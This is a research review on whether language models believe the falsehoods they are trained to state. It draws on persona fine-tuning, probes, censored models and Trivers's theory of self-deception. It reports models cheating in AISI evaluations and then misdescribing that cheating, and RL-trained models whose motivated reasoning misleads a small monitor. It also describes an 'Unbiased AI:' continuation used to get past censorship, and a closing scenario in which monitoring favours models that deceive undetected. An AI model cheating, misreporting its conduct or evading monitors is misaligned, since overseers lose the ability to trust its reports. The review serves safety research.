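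Persona fine-tuning barely changed the probe's output, as the comparison with an actor predicts. But a good actor playing Darwin would defend Darwin's opinions, and these models gave up most of their characters' beliefs after a single line of doubt, often while still speaking as the character. The persona had some effect, since the models kept more of those beliefs than of the matched falsehoods, which they defended only 0.5% of the time.

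The models with Open Character Training fit the prediction better, because they usually defended the character's false beliefs and reasoned from them while the probe's scores moved only a little. But they may have been doing more than acting, since they denied modern truths, which the character couldn't have accepted, 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A probe retrained on these models also scored such truths lower, although the original model's probe didn't confirm this.

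Sturgeon and colleagues kept the persona's prompt in place while they tested the fine-tuned models. They therefore did not test the actor analogy's most distinctive prediction, that the model should return to the truth when it steps out of the role.

The misaligned model is the least like an actor. It defended its falsehoods more often than the true statements it was given (56% against 35%), as we would expect of a self-deceiver. However, its medical training gives it no obvious motive to protect claims about atrocities. A character who enjoys saying outrageous things might also defend them more stubbornly than ordinary facts.

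Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning directs the model to a character it can already play, while emergent misalignment changes how it represents the world more broadly. To check whether the misaligned models had simply received more training, they compared them with character models trained with the same recipe and number of examples, which still shifted less. There is no such check for the difference between these experiments and the ones with synthetic documents. Since 300 answers are far fewer than 40,000 documents, the amount of training data could explain some of the difference between playing Darwin and believing that Roman concrete absorbs methane.

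### When the internal reading and the challenge disagree

If a truth probe can miss style, coherence or some other confusion, another way of reading the network might help. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a method that turns activations into words. They wanted a single model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt, so that researchers wouldn't have to train a new model for each claim.

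In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different false claims, each document preceded by a tag stating its claim. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen. They counted a reply as showing belief only if it acted on the claim and neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, a trained model calculated the company's age from that date and introduced the date in its reasoning with "I remember".

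Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to examine the model's internal activations. A language model's last step converts the activations of its final layer into probabilities for the next word. The lens multiplies an earlier layer's activations by a matrix that estimates their effect on the final layer, then applies the same last step. This produces a list of words that the earlier activations point towards. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model was answering.

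These words came up often when the original model processed a false claim. In the trained model, a false claim in the tag produced almost none, about as few as a true one. The reading was higher when the same false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, so the lens hadn't stopped working on the trained model.

Yet the trained model was easier to argue out of its claims than models trained on documents about one claim each. In the push-back test, a user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, and a model passed only if it asserted the claim both at the start and at the end. Training on the tag still worked better than only prompting the original model.

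The lens may have missed the model's doubt, since a network could represent a claim as false without pointing towards the word "false". But the model could also have given up the claim without any hidden doubt, because it had only one sentence in favour of the claim and the user cited authorities against it. Similarly, the woman with the bad textbook might sincerely believe the 90 °C figure and still drop it when a chemist tells her she is wrong.

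A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, showed the opposite problem. After the same kind of training, it acted on about 90% of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Most of the time when it seemed to believe a claim, it was openly following the tag. A test that checked only whether the answer matched the claim would have counted this as a great success.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for acting on a claim without mentioning where it came from. This improved several scores, but a sign of belief is weaker evidence once training targets it. They warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more deeply.

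No single test can settle whether a model believes what it says, but the results of different tests are related. Among the persona models, claims one standard deviation above the average probe score survived a challenge about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for claims one standard deviation below it. But the average correlation was only 0.21, so a probe score poorly predicts how any particular exchange will go. Someone who wants to know whether the boiling-point model will mislead a cook should ask it about cooking rather than infer the answer from a probe or a debate about physics.

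### Models that censor what they know

In all these experiments, researchers chose a falsehood and trained a model to state it. This may produce odd, narrow behaviour that is a poor guide to the models people use. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked how government policy has affected Uyghur traditions in Xinjiang, Qwen3-32B typically replied that the government had always protected them, but occasionally it described the restrictions accurately.

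Casademunt and colleagues compiled 90 questions on 12 such topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. They took more than 1,500 reference facts from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, and had another model check them. Then they tried to get the censored models to state these facts without training the models on the topics.

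One of the most effective methods was to drop the chat format and let the model continue a piece of text. The text contained an evasive answer attributed to a "Chinese AI", then a statement that a more objective system would answer differently, and ended with the words "Unbiased AI:". The model's continuation often contained many of the missing facts. Showing the model 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions also helped, as did fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. No method removed all the false answers.

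These results are good evidence that the models had the knowledge. As Wang and colleagues explain in their work on dishonest models, honesty training that contains none of the facts in question can't have taught them to the model, so any improvement must draw on what the model already had. The same reasoning applies to the "Unbiased AI" text, which might encourage a model to criticize the government but doesn't identify the symbols people use to remember Tiananmen Square.

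The censored models look a lot like Havel's greengrocer, who displays the official slogan and says something else at home. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A compartmentalized believer would be more likely than the greengrocer to correct himself once someone put the two claims side by side. But the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so it could recognise a falsehood every time and still repeat it to the next user.

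The evidence doesn't clearly favour lip service over acting. Replacing a "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI" might remove the pressure to conform, or it might give the network a different part to play. In some of these continuations the model still stated falsehoods, but presented them as what a censored model would say. That suggests it could represent both speakers and tell them apart.

### Denials of experience

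Researchers could check the censored models' answers against historical facts, but they have no such check when a model says it has no feelings or experiences. A developer can train a model to say this, but nobody knows whether it is false, or what it would mean for the model to know it was false.

Some statements models make about themselves are easy to check. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow secret instructions written in a simple code and to deny knowing about them. The model followed the instructions, including ones it hadn't seen before, which showed that its denials were false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that models sometimes deny abilities they clearly have in other contexts. A user can show that such a denial is false by getting the model to do the task, but there is no similar way to check a model's statements about whether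 it has experiences.

Honesty methods don't solve this problem. Suppose that, after general honesty training, a model stops denying that it has experiences and starts claiming them. The training may have removed a trained falsehood, or it may have made the model write more like the people in its training data, who do have experiences and say so. A truth probe trained on statements about cities could score "I have feelings" as true for the same reason.

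The comparison with self-deception therefore has no basis here, because it requires the denial to conflict with a truth that the model has evidence for. A developer could still ask whether the model's denial is consistent across settings, or whether training it to make the denial makes it less honest about other things, but neither answer would show whether the denial is true.

### Does a clash between answer and probe amount to two beliefs?

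Even when researchers know the truth, a model's answer and a probe reading can disagree for reasons that have little to do with holding two beliefs. A model that says 90 °C while a probe favours 100 °C would meet the dual-belief requirement if the answer and the reading each counted as a belief. Gur and Sackeim struggled to show that people meet this requirement.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of probes trained on the models' activations, and distinguished three kinds of disagreement. When asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, for example, a model might assign more probability to "yes" while the probe assigns more to "no". Earlier researchers had compared such cases to human deception.

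Liu and colleagues used the label "deception", which they put in quotation marks, only for cases in which the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They made no claim about the model's intentions. They used "confabulation" for cases in which the answer is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure, and "heterogeneity" for cases in which answers and probes do better on different questions, so neither is simply a more accurate version of the other.

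Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three question sets and common on the third, where the probes also made many errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from their confidence more closely matching how often they were right.

To test whether answers and probes held different information, Liu and colleagues mixed their probabilities:

p(mixed) = λ × p(probe) + (1 − λ) × p(answer),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen on a separate set of questions. If the answers contained nothing that the probe lacked, the best mixture should be the probe alone. But on science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time, its probe 88.6%, and the mixture 90.5%. This is closer to Elga and Rayo's picture, in which different tasks have access to different information, than to a hidden true belief behind a false statement.

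These models were small and had not been trained to state particular falsehoods. Fine-tuning can make a false answer very confident, so confident clashes may be more common in models that have been trained this way. The distinctions still help in interpreting the results of persona fine-tuning. After it, the characters' false beliefs had an average probe score of 0.43, while truths that the characters accepted scored 0.86. Training had raised the score for the false beliefs by only 0.05, so it must have started at about 0.38. These claims therefore did not score as clearly false even before training, perhaps because many of them sound plausible. A fluent assertion with a middling probe score looks more like confabulation than like two opposed convictions.

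A probe may also measure something other than truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may track how coherent or likely a statement is. They argue that it doesn't simply detect what the character would say, because the direction that separates a character's beliefs from other falsehoods is almost at right angles to the truth direction. This answers the worry about characters, but the probe could still be tracking likelihood, since a sentence can be likely for reasons unrelated to any character.

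Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences are a better reply, because a probe that followed likelihood would have failed on them. But their tests used simple facts in contexts where the model had not been trained to state falsehoods. Fine-tuning may make "water boils at 90 °C" the likelier sentence in an answer to a user, while "water boils at 100 °C" remains likelier in most other text. A probe that favoured 100 °C might then be detecting a surviving belief or a surviving habit of wording, and researchers would have to vary the wording and the context to tell which. The same problem applies to the fine-tuning experiments with graded wrong answers.

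*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, raises a more basic problem with attributing beliefs to language models. It follows Dennett in attributing beliefs where this predicts behaviour. We can usually guess what an animal wants, so we can work out what it believes from what it does. A dog that keeps returning to a cupboard probably wants food and believes there is some inside. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In plain conversation, we also can't check what it says against what it does, because it only produces words.

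A model's beliefs may also change from one prompt to another. When the DeepMind researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get it to admit to being Gemini. The effect was weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, and in many more elaborate scenarios Gemini returned to its usual identity as soon as they said it could stop playing a role. They think the plain statement may have changed what the model believed about itself in that conversation. If so, it would be a mistake to treat its answer in one context as its real belief and a different answer elsewhere as a lie.

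A model's later report may not reveal its earlier state, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains. Suppose someone asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "done", and later asks which number it chose. If the model uses randomness only for the final answer, its state just before that answer is identical in every run, yet it may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another. It can't have chosen a different number in each run beforehand. The same problem affects the usual way of finding out whether a model believes a falsehood it stated, which is to ask it. The censored models could often call their own answers false, which seems to show that they knew, but those reports may not reveal what they believed when they answered.

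Similarly, a censored model that calls its answer false shows that it can recognise the falsehood when asked, but not that it registered the falsehood while writing. Shkolnikov also points out that models usually pick words partly at random, so one false answer may come from a model that strongly favoured the true one. Repeated sampling deals with this randomness. Checking whether the model registered the falsehood while writing requires readings taken as it produces the answer, like those from the Jacobian lens, and these have their own uncertainties.

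None of this rules out two beliefs. The strongest case for them is the model that used a false inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but rejected it in favour of the true law when asked to criticise a text. If the pattern held across many problems and texts, attributing a different belief to the model for each kind of task would predict its behaviour better than attributing only one. But these beliefs would be like Lewis's about Nassau Street and the railway, which he held because he had never considered them together. The model would be deceiving itself only if something kept it from applying the true law to the physics problems because of what that law would reveal, and neither the physics answers nor the probe readings provide evidence of that.

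## Do models reason towards the conclusions they were trained to reach?

If the model with two laws of gravity was deceiving itself, something must have pushed its thinking towards one of them. In people, a wish or a fear does this, and its influence often shows in how they argue. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look there for signs of a similar influence.

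### Motives and their stand-ins

Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for selecting and weighing considerations to reach a conclusion one already favours. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines a motive as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of the reasoning. Some motives make people more careful. For example, people who expect to justify their verdict in a mock murder trial rely less on the evidence they heard first. The motives that matter for self-deception are directional, meaning the person wants a particular conclusion.

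People who want to reach a particular conclusion still can't believe whatever they like. Kunda argues that they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Wanting the conclusion biases what they remember and which rules they apply. In experiments that Kunda ran with Sanitioso and Fong, people who had come to think introversion desirable were quicker to recall introverted episodes from their own lives than people who had come to think extraversion desirable. But extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did. People feel objective because they don't realize that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

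In the 1970s, critics argued that psychologists could explain all such results without appealing to motives. A student who usually does well may blame a bad mark on the exam because his record makes that the more likely explanation. The same problem is harder to resolve with language models.

Kunda deliberately leaves open how a mind represents its motives, so it is reasonable to look for something in a model that could serve as a motive. One candidate is a tendency that reward reinforced during training, which stays in the weights. Another is a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer, which affects only that conversation.

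### Rewarding a choice, then forbidding it

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied reinforced tendencies in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. They used three sets of prompts. In the first, the user had to choose between a reward now and a larger one later, and in the second, between a safe option and a gamble. The third consisted of 300 harmful requests.

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 replies, each with reasoning followed by an answer. Howe and Carroll scored the replies automatically, then trained the model to make replies like the best one more likely and those like the worst less likely. When the prompt posed a choice, a reply scored 1 for recommending the option they wanted and 0 otherwise. They trained a separate model in each direction, so one learned to recommend the immediate reward and another the later one. Including the model that learned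 to comply with harmful requests, there were five settings.

They then tested each model with a "constitution" in its system prompt, a list of principles that required the opposite of what it had learned. The models followed these principles less as training progressed. Their reasoning often worked through the principles and reinterpreted them rather than ignoring them. One model recommended an immediate reward under principles that favoured long-term benefit. It misread a principle about helpfulness and played down one about creating value, suggesting that the larger reward might not be needed in a year's time. Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would help to combat racism.

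A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). It received the principles, the user's prompt, the reasoning and a list of warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The average grade rose steadily over training.

To check the model's grades, one of the two researchers rated 50 examples from a single setting. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, but in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. When Howe and Carroll reduced the scale to two classes, 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

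This is good agreement, but it shows only that the grader applied the idea much as one informed person did. Both could compare the principles with what the model was arguing for, so they may have judged reasoning to be more biased simply because it led to disobedience. The grades did closely follow the rate of disobedience.

The prompt may also have encouraged rationalization. For the choices, it asked the model to state the answer it believed was correct before going through the principles. When Howe and Carroll instead told the models to follow the principles rigorously, they did so more often. In most settings, though, the models still followed the principles less as training went on, and motivated reasoning still rose, if less smoothly.

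The most persuasive result comes from two models trained in opposite directions, one to recommend the safe option and the other to recommend the gamble. Each then received principles that required the opposite choice, and both increasingly argued for the option they had learned to recommend. The merits of the options can't explain this, because the models argued for opposite sides of the same kind of choice. The design resembles Kunda's caffeine study, in which the same article convinced people to different degrees depending on whether it threatened them.

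It is less clear how far this applies to the models people use. Howe and Carroll tested one small model and ran each experiment once. They also doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on data that conflicted with its own principles, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the data did.

### A faithful record of biased thinking

Developers sometimes use one model to read another's reasoning and flag bad behaviour. Howe and Carroll tested whether motivated reasoning could mislead such a reader. Their small reader was Llama 3 8B without the extra training. They counted the replies it correctly flagged when given only the principles and the answer, but approved when also given the reasoning.

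The number of these cases rose over training in every setting. This doesn't show that the reasoning became more persuasive, because the models were also breaking the principles more often, which gave the reader more chances to be misled. A larger reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. The small reader's mistakes still matter, because developers often use small models for this job to save time and money.

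Howe and Carroll argue that motivated reasoning can still be faithful. Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and reasoning is motivated if that process leans towards a conclusion fixed in advance. Motivated reasoning is therefore not necessarily dishonest, and making models write down what they are really thinking would not by itself remove the bias.

Suppose Sam's wife is having an affair, and he keeps a diary of every step in the reasoning that convinced him she is faithful. The diary would contain no lies, and a friend who read it might well be convinced too.

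If the boiling-point model is lying and its reasoning is faithful, the reasoning should include 100 °C and the decision to conceal it. If the model is deceiving itself, faithful reasoning might contain only arguments for 90 °C. Reasoning that supports 90 °C and never includes the true figure could therefore come from a lying model whose reasoning omits the lie, or from a biased model whose reasoning is faithful. Howe and Carroll didn't test whether their models' reasoning was faithful, so their results fit either possibility.

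### Following a hint without mentioning it

To find out whether a model's reasoning text leaves out an influence on its answer, researchers need to know what the model would have answered without that influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models thousands of multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint towards each option. Some hints attributed the answer to an expert, while others placed it in the model's own previous turn or in a tag labelling it as correct.

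They sorted the hinted replies into three main categories:

- Motivated: without the hint the model chose another option, and with it the model switched to the hinted one.
- Resistant: the model kept its original answer, which wasn't the hinted one.
- Aligned: the model chose the hinted option both times.

Putting the answer into the model's previous turn made the models switch answers most often, and the tag did so least often. The models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and were much easier to sway on common-sense questions. This fits Kunda's view that people need a plausible justification for what they want to believe, since a wrong answer to an equation is harder to justify.

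Motivated and aligned replies can contain much the same reasoning, because both argue for the hinted option. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin left out replies whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert". They then trained classifiers on the models' activations to detect the motivated replies.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers scored between 65% and 82% at predicting which replies would be motivated, where guessing would score 50%. In the narrower task of telling motivated replies from aligned ones, they did about as well at this stage as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all of the reasoning. Classifiers that used the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for one of the three models.

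Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model may commit to the hinted answer early and then write a justification for it, which would be rationalization in the ordinary sense. But a model that is unsure of an answer is probably easier to sway, so the classifiers may have detected uncertainty about the question rather than a commitment to the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their classifiers rely on help cause the switch.

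They also trained classifiers to recover which option the hint had pointed to. In one example, with Qwen-3-8B and an expert's hint, a classifier on one of the middle layers was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected by chance midway through, then rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to have set the hint aside while it reasoned and returned to it to answer.

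This is suggestive, but a model can return to the hint without following it. Classifiers could usually recover the hinted option at the end of the reasoning even when the model had rejected it. A fair-minded person might also check their answer against the expert's before settling on it.

A more basic problem with treating the hint as a motive is that an expert's opinion is evidence, so changing one's answer because of it can be reasonable. The reply is misleading because the reasoning gives other grounds for the answer and never mentions the expert. Similarly, a pupil who copies from a clever neighbour and then invents the working misrepresents how he got the answer, but he needn't have wanted that answer to be right before he saw it.

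### Excuses and essays

People can also be motivated to judge their own conduct kindly, and some models explain their behaviour in ways that sound like excuses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find a hidden code by hacking a simulated computer system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model analysed tried to break the rules or go outside the task at least some of the time.

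When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they didn't consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half of the time. Even when they admitted it, they often described it as allowed. This resembles someone who has talked himself into thinking he did nothing wrong. But AISI notes that the models may have misunderstood the rules, and it uses the word "cheating" without implying that they meant to deceive. In some cases, a model explicitly considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating before going ahead. That makes misunderstanding less likely in those cases, and it also makes self-deception less likely, unless the model then persuaded itself that the action was acceptable.

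Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, borrowed the essay-writing method from research on cognitive dissonance. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. In the larger of two studies, with 900 runs, they required a particular kind of essay in half of the prompts. In the rest, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

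The ratings moved towards the position the essay took, and they moved further when the prompt offered a choice. Compared with unrelated essays, favourable essays raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations without a choice and 1.24 with one. Unfavourable essays lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and 1.09 with one. Lehr and colleagues also considered whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, and so persuaded itself more. They had another model score the essays, and taking these scores into account barely changed the result.

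Lehr and colleagues grant that the essay might affect the ratings, since a model's replies depend on all the text before them. But they argue that this wouldn't explain the effect of choice, which they attribute to something that functions like a human sense of self. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that everything a model writes depends on the preceding text, including the part that offers a choice, so the influence of that text isn't a rival explanation. They add that models respond to prompts in many ways that people find unintuitive. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They also say that new data rebut the criticism.

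The critics seem right that the effect of choice doesn't require a self. The persona selection model suggests a simpler explanation, that the network infers what sort of character is writing. Someone who freely writes praise of Putin is more likely to admire him than someone who does so under orders, so the network should adjust its ratings more after a free choice. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes from their behaviour in a similar way.

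In the large replication of the essay experiment, reminding students that they could refuse made no detectable difference. On this point, GPT-4o fit dissonance theory better than the students did. The model may have learned the pattern from the many descriptions of dissonance experiments in its training data.

### Mele's conditions

A model that met all six of Mele's conditions would be a clear case of self-deception. The best candidate is Howe and Carroll's model that learned to recommend the immediate reward. Preferring less money sooner is partly a matter of taste, so the claim to test is that recommending the immediate reward follows the principles in the prompt.

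That claim is false, as Mele's first condition requires, because the principles favoured the later reward. The other experiments fit this condition less well. Mirtaheri and Belkin attached hints to every option, so a hint could move a model from a wrong answer to the right one. There is also no correct rating of Putin from which GPT-4o could depart.

A motive must also bias how the model treats the evidence. The model's reasoning is biased, since it misreads some principles and plays down others, and comparing the models trained in opposite directions suggests that reward determines the direction of the bias. The most disputed point is whether anything here counts as a motive.

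Next, the biased treatment has to cause the belief. This condition may well fail, because the model might have recommended the immediate reward even without the biased reasoning. Howe and Carroll think their tasks didn't require written reasoning. A researcher could test for causation by deleting the biased passages, or replacing them with a fair reading of the principles, and seeing whether the answer changes.

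Some evidence suggests that reasoning can change how a model assesses something. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, quotes the abstract of a study in which models appeared to regard harmful requests as less harmful after reasoning about them. This condition requires that kind of effect, but the study's models and type of training differed from Howe and Carroll's. The bias might also occur inside the network before it writes anything, in which case the condition could be met even if the written reasoning had no effect. Nobody has observed such a process in Howe and Carroll's models.

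Mele's fourth condition, that the available evidence favours the opposite conclusion, is easily met. The prompt contains the principles and the options, and even the small reader could often detect from the answer alone that the model had broken the principles. It is less clear whether the hint experiments meet the condition, because an expert's opinion is part of the evidence.

Models have no clear counterpart to the requirement that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong, because nobody knows what would make a model's doubt conscious. A researcher could use a measurable substitute, such as the probability the model assigns to "this breaks the principles" when asked before it starts reasoning, but Howe and Carroll didn't measure this. The closest thing to a suspicion in these experiments is the reasoning by AISI's models about whether an action would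 be cheating.

The last condition requires reflective, critical reasoning that the person wrongly regards as properly directed. The model's text has the right form, because the model considers how each principle applies, one at a time. It is unknown whether the model would judge its own reasoning to be fair, but it plausibly would, since the small reader, a copy of the same model without the extra training, sometimes found the reasoning convincing. Howe and Carroll suggest testing whether models can report problems with their own reasoning.

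Mele doesn't require conscious doubt in every case, so a model could count as self-deceived without anything like it. The model would still need a motive, and its biased reasoning would have to affect what it concluded.

### Is a reinforced tendency a desire?

A critic can object that training only made one kind of answer more likely. A man who says "fine, thanks" out of habit when he is ill doesn't necessarily want to believe he is well. Likewise, a model can be very likely to recommend the immediate reward without any preference about it.

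The critic also has an explanation for the biased arguments. In human writing, reasons usually support the conclusion that follows them. A network that is likely to end with "take it now" may write reasons for taking it now because that makes the text coherent. This resembles the 1970s argument that people's conclusions follow from their expectations rather than their wishes. Kunda's reply to that argument relies partly on dissonance experiments in which people changed their attitudes only if they felt aroused and couldn't attribute the feeling to something else. The experiments on models didn't measure anything comparable.

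One reply is that the comparison doesn't need a desire in the full sense. According to *Explainability Through Systematicity*, a language model could strive for consistency without desires or consciousness if it had robust dispositions to produce consistent answers and correct inconsistent ones. By a similar standard, Howe and Carroll's model strives for the immediate reward if it keeps returning to it despite obstacles. It did this to some extent, since it found ways around principles that appeared only after training. This behavior is much more flexible than a habit like saying "fine, thanks".

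This reply is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour, but the coherence explanation also accounts for new arguments against new principles. The two explanations' predictions differ more clearly when the model has nothing to justify. Someone who badly wants money now will probably overestimate the risk that a later payment never arrives, even if nobody asks him what he would choose. A researcher could ask the model only how likely a company is to pay what it has promised. If the model's distorted arguments come only from keeping its text coherent, its estimate should be about the same as before training.

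A low estimate wouldn't settle the matter, though, because training might have selected an impatient character who has always distrusted promises and could hold this belief without distorting any evidence. To distinguish the two explanations, the researcher could vary whether the immediate or the later reward depends on the company. A model with something like a motive to favour the immediate reward should doubt the company when the later reward depends on it and trust the same company when the immediate one does, whereas a character who simply distrusts promises should doubt it both times.

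## Could training favour self-deception because it makes deception more convincing?

Even if a reinforced tendency can act like a motive, it isn't clear why training would produce a model that believes its own falsehoods, when one that lies would give the same answers. Human self-deception raises a similar puzzle, because people who misjudge the world tend to make worse decisions. We might expect natural selection to have removed self-deception unless it also helps in some way. Robert Trivers thought it helps people deceive others.

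### Trivers's hypothesis

Trivers suggested in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that self-deception evolved because it makes deception more convincing. Animals often gain by deceiving each other, so selection favours those that can spot deception. This in turn favours deceivers who don't know the truth, because they can't give it away. For example, a seller who sincerely believes that his car has never been in a crash has no lie to hide when he tells a buyer so.

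Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) give the fullest statement of the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that self-deceivers avoid both the signs that give conscious liars away and the mental effort of lying. Self-deceivers may also receive less punishment if someone discovers the deception, since people forgive honest mistakes more readily than lies. People who overrate themselves also appear more confident than they should, which brings social advantages.

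Von Hippel and Trivers explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by appealing to divisions within the mind, such as the one between conscious and unconscious memories. The seller might have an unconscious memory of the crash. But von Hippel and Trivers also count biased searches for information as self-deception, so the seller might instead avoid having the car inspected and never learn about the crash.

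### Objections

Several psychologists published objections alongside von Hippel and Trivers's article. The most damaging concerns how well people detect lies, because believing a lie gives the liar little advantage if others rarely notice lying anyway. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, argues that the research contradicts the claim that people detect lies well. Von Hippel and Trivers thought that laboratory studies underestimate this ability because they mostly involve strangers telling lies that hardly matter. That is plausible, but it only gives a reason to doubt the existing evidence and doesn't show that people detect lies well.

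In *Get thee to a laboratory*, Dunning (2011) thinks many psychological findings count against the theory and that it needs direct tests. He also suggests that people might deceive best by not caring about the truth. A seller who has never wondered whether his car was in a crash can praise it without lying or believing anything false.

Self-deception may also have a disadvantage that the theory neglects. Humphrey (2011), in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, argues that people who can't see their own deceit will be worse at recognising it in others. Albert Bandura returned to the old paradox that people can't make themselves believe something while knowing it to be false. Biased searching avoids this paradox, as it does on Mele's account, but it also makes the seller less like a liar who has hidden the truth from himself.

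In their reply, von Hippel and Trivers concluded that none of the objections required major changes to the theory. Dunning's request for experiments was harder to answer by argument, and economists later ran some.

### Does believing it help?

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. They told half the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. The other half didn't know about the interviews yet. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in their group, and the payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

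Half of the participants must be in the top two, so an unbiased average would be 50%. The average estimate was 57.8% among those who didn't know about the interviews and 62.0% among those who expected to persuade someone. The difference is small, and it is no longer statistically significant if one participant who gave an estimate of 5% is excluded. But the difference was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, where the averages were 54.4% and 60.8%.

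Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether confidence made people more persuasive by giving participants an unreliable clue about their results. The clue was the colour of a ball they drew. Participants in the top two had a 75% chance of drawing a black ball, and the others had a 25% chance. Luck therefore made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Each participant then met four interviewers and said a single sentence, giving the percentage chance that they were in the top two. The interviewers could earn money by judging accurately.

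Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 after accounting for the percentage people stated, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.55). This suggests some of their confidence showed in how they spoke or looked.

If Trivers is right, real confidence should matter more when the audience is better at spotting lies. The researchers gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, but too few participants in those sessions drew a misleading ball for the results to be informative. The experiment therefore supports the claim that confidence persuades, but it doesn't show that confidence works by helping people avoid detection.

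The participants also didn't know their results, so they could become overconfident without rejecting anything they knew. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to produce good news, which might be how they became overconfident. The added confidence made them more persuasive.

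People who argue for a living, or hope to, might be less susceptible to persuading themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 competitive debaters, who had 15 minutes to prepare arguments for a randomly assigned side. Before speaking, they were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side. The effects were about 21% as large as the average in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accurate beliefs was increased tenfold.

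Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores, as Trivers would expect. However, the more experienced and successful debaters changed their factual beliefs less, the reverse of what we might expect if believing one's case were essential to arguing it well. Part of the change came from debaters spending more effort on arguments for their own side, so it could be a side effect of preparing a case, whether or not it evolved to help people persuade.

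### From evolution to training

Training also keeps whatever works, so Trivers's argument may apply to it. Suppose a company sells a faulty kettle that switches off when the water reaches 90 °C, and trains a chatbot to deal with complaints. Human graders score the answers and prefer those that satisfy customers. Telling customers that water boils at 90 °C satisfies them more than admitting the fault.

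The company doesn't want its chatbot to lie, so it adds a monitor that reads the chatbot's reasoning and applies a truth probe to its activations. If the chatbot knows that water boils at 100 °C but answers 90 °C, it might mention the true figure in its reasoning, or the probe might classify its answer as false, and the monitor penalizes either sign. A chatbot that represents 90 °C as the true boiling point would give the same answer without triggering the penalty, so training might favour it over one that lies.

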